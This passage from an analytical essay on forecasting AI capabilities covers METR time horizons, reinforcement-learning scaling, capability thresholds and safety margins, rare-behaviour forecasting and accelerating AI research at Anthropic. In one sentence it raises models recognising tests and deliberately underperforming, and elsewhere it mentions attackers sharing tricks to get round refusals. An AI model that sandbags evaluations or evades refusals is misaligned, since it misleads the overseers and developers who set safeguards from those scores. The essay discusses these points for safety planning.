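Adding long tasks narrows the interval. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14, and this lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the horizon estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others take. Timing a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers can spare the weeks it would take.

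METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

That notice makes Cotra's forecast hard to test, because the task suite could no longer measure the horizon precisely. The measurement for Opus 4.6 was consistent with a true horizon of 5.3 hours or 66 hours. At 5.3 hours, the model had hardly improved on Opus 4.5 and her forecast of 24 hours still looked reasonable, but at 66 hours the forecast had failed within a month. Cotra therefore also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks of more than 8 hours at least some of the time, and agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game, work that would take people weeks or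 months.

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. (He gives four months as the original doubling time, which makes the trend look almost unchanged, but METR's figure in 2025 was seven.)

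A working week is about 40 hours, which is close to the forecast from the trend since 2023 and twice the forecast from the trend since 2019. If 40 hours is still the best figure at the end of December, Cotra's January median will have been too low by a factor of about 1.7, and her March guess too high by a factor of at least 2.5. These comparisons with her forecasts assume that the new tasks are equivalent to those she had in mind, which they may not be.

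The update also tested models on work that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and a forecaster who extends it to research judgement is extrapolating to a different metric as well as a later date.

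METR has begun to use measures that don't depend on a supply of ever longer tasks. To assess Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster with the help of a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Such tests can still separate models that would all pass an ordinary task, but their results need another conversion before they can go on the old time-horizon plot.

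### Was the acceleration temporary?

Growth sped up at about the time developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in December 2024. Some forecasters argue that the faster growth can't last. A developer that uses 1 per cent of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that fifty-fold, to 50 per cent, without more total compute. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. They therefore expect the doubling time to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

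The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no such slowdown. This is weak evidence against the argument, because a doubling time fitted to a long series of models would change only slowly after a recent shift in the trend.

People had also expected too much from reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that greatly scaling it up might produce an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2.3 hours on the suite METR then used. Progress sped up without any very large jump, and Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 before that.

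Khatri and colleagues studied the returns to reinforcement learning directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted a saturating curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 20 per cent, A is 60 per cent and B is 1, the model solves 40 per cent of the problems at C_mid, 56 per cent with ten times as much compute and just under 60 per cent with a hundred times as much. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours and accurately forecast the second half, which is an extrapolation distance of two.

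Their results support the claim that a single run of reinforcement learning has diminishing returns, but they don't imply that time horizons will level off. A run's ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe, so a developer with a better model starts a new curve with a higher ceiling. A series of such curves, each starting before the last has flattened, could look like steady exponential growth for as long as developers keep finding improvements.

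METR gives two reasons for not fitting a saturating curve to the horizons themselves. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is the better one, and it also means that an exponential's good fit is not evidence against a later ceiling, much as Blasius could not tell from his pipe-friction data where his law would fail. METR also compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either.

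### Converting human time into difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve that could only rise. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

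The flexible curve predicted success on held-out groups of tasks better than the baseline on all 12 measures tried. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and hardly at all for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. When rescaled to match METR's axis, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's plot may therefore track general ability at software tasks well, even where its values in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

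The more serious problem for forecasting is that the nearly straight relation between task length and difficulty may not hold beyond a day. The existing tasks take up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation should continue for longer ones. Suppose that, past 24 hours, each doubling of length adds only half as much difficulty as before. An improvement that used to double the horizon would then quadruple it, and a doubling time of four months would fall to two even if models kept improving at the same rate. If difficulty rose faster, the horizon would appear to stall.

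Cotra gives a reason to expect the first outcome. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project divides into parts fairly well, and a year-long one nearly always does. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might then manage much longer projects by assigning the parts to copies of itself. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, that has been close to the time one person would take, but the gap could grow quickly for longer tasks.

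Under METR's definition, 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. But most long projects fall between that and a single indivisible problem, so someone has to judge how to count them.

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so nobody can say whether ability itself grows exponentially. This is right about ability in general, but a forecast that a model will complete a specified set of 40-hour tasks by a specified date doesn't need such a scale.

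### Errors in the timings and the gap with real work

If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the slope of the trend would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

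An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest workers, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and growth would appear slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Independent measurements would also help, but 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample came from METR's programme.

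A different objection is that benchmark tasks are unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal tasks. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one for the same model at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from an index of many tests rather than from METR's own measurements, which adds some uncertainty.

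METR would not be surprised by a large gap. It says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. It also says that its timings come from people new to each project, who are slower than experienced staff. It expects horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all economically valuable work.

Those replies explain a difference in level but not in growth. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. METR had earlier found similar exponential trends in several other fields, with different horizons in each. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell which pattern real work follows. But if Naam is right, the gap will widen with each new model, and a correction factor calculated today would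 soon be too small.

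## Forecasting dangerous capabilities

AI developers also use forecasts to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires those safeguards. A developer needs to know before training whether its next model may cross a threshold, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and better security can take many months to build. The developer needs to reassess this before release, because nobody can recall a model that outsiders have downloaded.

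The thresholds that get the most attention are for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has one.

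Because these thresholds are not test scores, a forecaster has to predict the model's scores and then judge how much a model with those scores would help a real attacker. Researchers can check the predicted scores once the model exists, but they can test the judgement only approximately, for example by watching volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks.

### How much margin to demand

Suppose that a false alarm, in which the developer delays a model to build safeguards it didn't need, costs F. A miss, in which a dangerous model goes out without them, costs M. If p is the chance that the model crosses the threshold, building the safeguards wastes (1 − p)F on average, and leaving them out costs pM. Building them is cheaper when

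p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act at a chance of 1 per cent.

The developer can turn that chance into a margin if it has forecast the compute at which the ability will appear, and if errors in such forecasts follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. There is then a 1 per cent chance that the ability will appear more than 2.33 standard errors below the forecast. If one standard error is a factor of two, the margin is a factor of 2^2.33, or about 5, so any model with more than a fifth of the forecast compute needs the safeguards.

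| Cost of a miss divided by cost of a false alarm | Chance at which to act, per cent | Margin if the standard error is a factor of 2 | Margin if it is a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 999 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 30 |

The margin depends more on the accuracy of the forecast than on the harm a catastrophe would do, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The margin rises from 5 to 8.5 if a miss does ten times as much harm, but from 5 to 13 if the standard error grows from a factor of two to a factor of three. For comparison, the error in Snell and colleagues' forecasts of emergent abilities could be equivalent to a factor of 2.3 to 9 in compute.

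The calculation is least trustworthy in its bottom rows, because small probabilities depend on how often very large forecasting errors occur. Forecasters have checked too few forecasts of dangerous capabilities to know how often that is.

### From fixed intervals to judgement

Under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic tested its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute and kept a sixfold buffer below each threshold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, defines the gap in effective compute between two models as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase compute to match the later model using the algorithms available at the time of the earlier one.

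Just before the next test was due, a model could have used up a factor of four of that buffer, leaving a factor of 1.5. With a standard error of a factor of two, that margin would suit a developer who thought a miss was only 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems far too low for biological weapons.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise figure. It also extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a model either to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold or to have stronger safeguards, but did not specify how far was sufficient.

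The current version has no interval tied to compute. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already covered. It no longer promises to meet its strictest safety recommendations on its own, because less careful developers might overtake one that paused.

A calendar interval works less well when progress speeds up. The policy's example of ordinary progress is a ninefold rise in effective compute a year, or threefold in six months. At double that pace, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, which exceeds the entire old buffer. The separate analyses could catch such a rise earlier, but only if Anthropic recognises it.

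OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also moved away from fixed testing intervals. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute doubled, but its 2025 version dropped that interval and stopped tracking persuasion as a danger. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its 2025 versions rely instead on alert thresholds, which are test scores low enough to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. They also allow for more frequent tests if progress speeds up. Giving up the old intervals was reasonable because there was little evidence for them, but outsiders now have to assess a company's judgement about when to test, which is harder than checking whether it tested at a sixfold increase.

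### Expert forecasts and trends in cyber and biology

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) tested the Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, cyberattack, self-proliferation (copying themselves and acquiring resources) and reasoning about themselves, and found no strong dangerous capabilities. Professional forecasters then estimated that models would do well on these tests between 2025 and 2029, depending on the capability. The early end of that range looks right for cyberattack, since Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for helping attackers.

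In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. It also reported that models succeeded about half the time on cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In biology and chemistry, models matched the institute's experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and beat them by up to 60 per cent a year later.

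An eight-month doubling time implies that cyber tasks would be 2.8 times as long by December 2026. If growth in cyber ability sped up as much as growth in METR's general time horizon did, to a doubling every 3.6 months, they would be about 10 times as long. Extending the institute's trend without newer data would be risky. The biology scores are even harder to use, because models can beat experts at answering questions long before they can guide a novice through the practical work. A weapon can fail at many steps, and written tests cover only some of them.

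### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

A different problem arises after training, when the developer has the model but can't test it on anything like as many queries as its users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* using extreme-value theory, the mathematics that engineers use to estimate the flood of a century from a few decades of river levels. Their method has four steps:

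1. Estimate for each test query the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour. This can be far too small to observe by sampling, but the developer can calculate the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, s = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score against the score itself. For many distributions, extreme-value theory predicts a straight line.
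4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to estimate the score of the worst query among n, and convert it back to a probability.

If the line is straight, the highest probability among n queries follows

−ln p_max = K · n^(−γ)

where K and γ are constants from the fit. This is a power law in the number of queries, with the same form as the one Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a billion and the worst of 1,000 has one in a million. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten.

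| Number of queries | Highest probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but among a million queries at least one would be quite likely to cause harm if a user repeated it.

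Jones and colleagues extrapolated to as many as 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. For the worst query, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured probability. That is accurate enough to warn of a behaviour nobody has seen. It is less impressive for common behaviours, because near the bottom of the table a tenfold error in probability is equivalent to a more than tenfold error in the number of queries.

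The method avoids the main difficulty of scaling laws because the model stays the same and only the number of queries grows. But it assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers. Attackers won't, because they look for queries that work and share them. A new trick for getting round a model's refusals would be a hidden variable that no fit to ordinary queries could account for.

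### Why a measured score may be too low

Everything so far depends on measurements of what existing models can do, and testers can easily underestimate that. A weak prompt, missing tools or a small budget can hide an ability. Costa notes that scores at a fixed budget can understate what systems can do or even change their ranking, and he recommends measuring how performance rises with the number of tokens, attempts and tools.

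Extra attempts matter most when an attacker can tell which one worked, as with a program that breaks into a computer. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, so the true chance would be lower, though usually still well above 5 per cent.

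Improvements made to a model after testing can put even a sound test out of date. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning and better tools, raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. A fivefold gain could have used up most of Anthropic's old sixfold buffer without any new training run. Anthropic's first policy set aside 1 per cent of compute for drawing out a model's abilities. The company later replaced that figure with a requirement to match the efforts expected of potential attackers, which is the right standard but harder to verify.

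Models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which would make any forecast based on their scores too low.

### Anthropic's progress in 2026

The most important forecast of this kind is now about AI research itself. Anthropic considers its research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI to progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to that progress, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 the company added that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

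METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning three times this year. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier work had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in its private report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section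 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's own estimate followed on 5 November, after its staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results.

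| Estimate | Recent pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The main estimate is 1.9, slightly below two, but if errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, that interval leaves roughly a 37 per cent chance that the true factor exceeds two. By the decision rule above, that chance is high enough to justify Anthropic adopting the safeguards if a miss would do more than 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm.

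Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used that right on most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this.

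The blogger nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI coding assistants with that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so they may have received the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI found a change of about this size after September 2024, with the best scores on its index rising by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. The lower estimate for all developers together also fits this explanation, since it includes companies that had sped up earlier.

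METR accepts part of this, because it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The two explanations differ mainly in what should happen next. If reinforcement learning gave a late boost, Anthropic's line should be steeper but still straight, whereas feedback from AI should keep making it steeper. The data from unreleased models may already favour feedback. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change of pace, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

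The question was still unsettled in early November, when Anthropic warned in its filing for a share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. If expected progress did not count, the threshold would give no warning before the acceleration began. Once the threshold is met, the policy requires an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions.

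### When AI speeds up its own development

Extrapolating at a constant rate assumes that whatever drives progress will keep growing as it has. That assumption fails if each model helps to build the next one. The table below gives progress in years' worth at the old pace, and every column starts at twice that pace. The speed stays constant in the first column. In the others, it changes by a fixed percentage with each year's worth of progress, rising because better models help with research or falling because new ideas become harder to find.

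| Months from now | Constant speed | 20 per cent faster | 50 per cent faster | 20 per cent slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 |

After three months, the values in the four columns are too close for any current measurement to tell apart, but after a year the highest is almost two and a half times the lowest. In the 50 per cent column, the formula reaches infinity after about 15 months, so some limit would have to slow growth before then.

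Even doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses Anthropic's example, in which better algorithms and more training compute each contribute a threefold rise a year, or ninefold together. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means an 81-fold rise. If compute keeps growing threefold, algorithms must contribute 27-fold, which is three times their old pace on the same scale. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra adds an allowance for the easiest ideas running out and estimates a speed-up of about 10, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12, though such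 reports share the weaknesses of the survey that METR criticised.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines where this feedback could stall. For it to continue, better models must supply more research labour, that labour must produce more research despite limited compute for experiments, and that research must produce still better models. He thinks recent evidence strongly supports the first condition and rules out the view that limited compute would prevent even a doubling of speed, though a compute shortage could still stop further acceleration. The benefits of some algorithms may also appear only in larger training runs, which more labour can't replace.

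Even forecasters who had tried to model the feedback were surprised. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right, a developer relying on either forecast would have needed a wide safety margin to be prepared.

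Lifland and colleagues now forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They get July or September 2027 by extending the recent rate without further acceleration, and mid-2028 by extending the staff's own estimates of their speed-up. Their model with feedback gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May. The dates depend heavily on a few months of data and assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

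### Forecasts or tests

The best argument for forecasts is that only they allow time to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, compares forecasts with the scenarios that defence planners use. Those planners prepare for plausible, serious attacks without first agreeing on how likely they are. The report recommends choosing in advance which observations should change the plan, such as AI agents completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

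Tests during training measure the actual network, so they don't require assumptions about how ability grows from one model to the next. They can also catch a sudden jump that smaller models gave no sign of. Results from a snapshot taken halfway through a run only have to be extrapolated by a factor of two in compute, much as a cold wind tunnel shortens the extrapolation from model aircraft to full-size ones. But test results come too late for a developer that hasn't started improving its security. Tests also become too easy as models improve, as METR's time-horizon tasks did.

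A developer should therefore use forecasts to decide when safeguards must be ready, and tests to decide whether training or release may go ahead. If the two disagree, the developer should act on the higher estimate until someone explains the difference, because underestimating a dangerous capability usually does more harm than overestimating it. The faster AI speeds up its own development, the sooner forecasts go out of date and the more often the developer needs to test. Anthropic's old rule of testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute made that adjustment automatically. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, the rule required a test about every seven and a half months, and with 81-fold growth it would require one about every four months.
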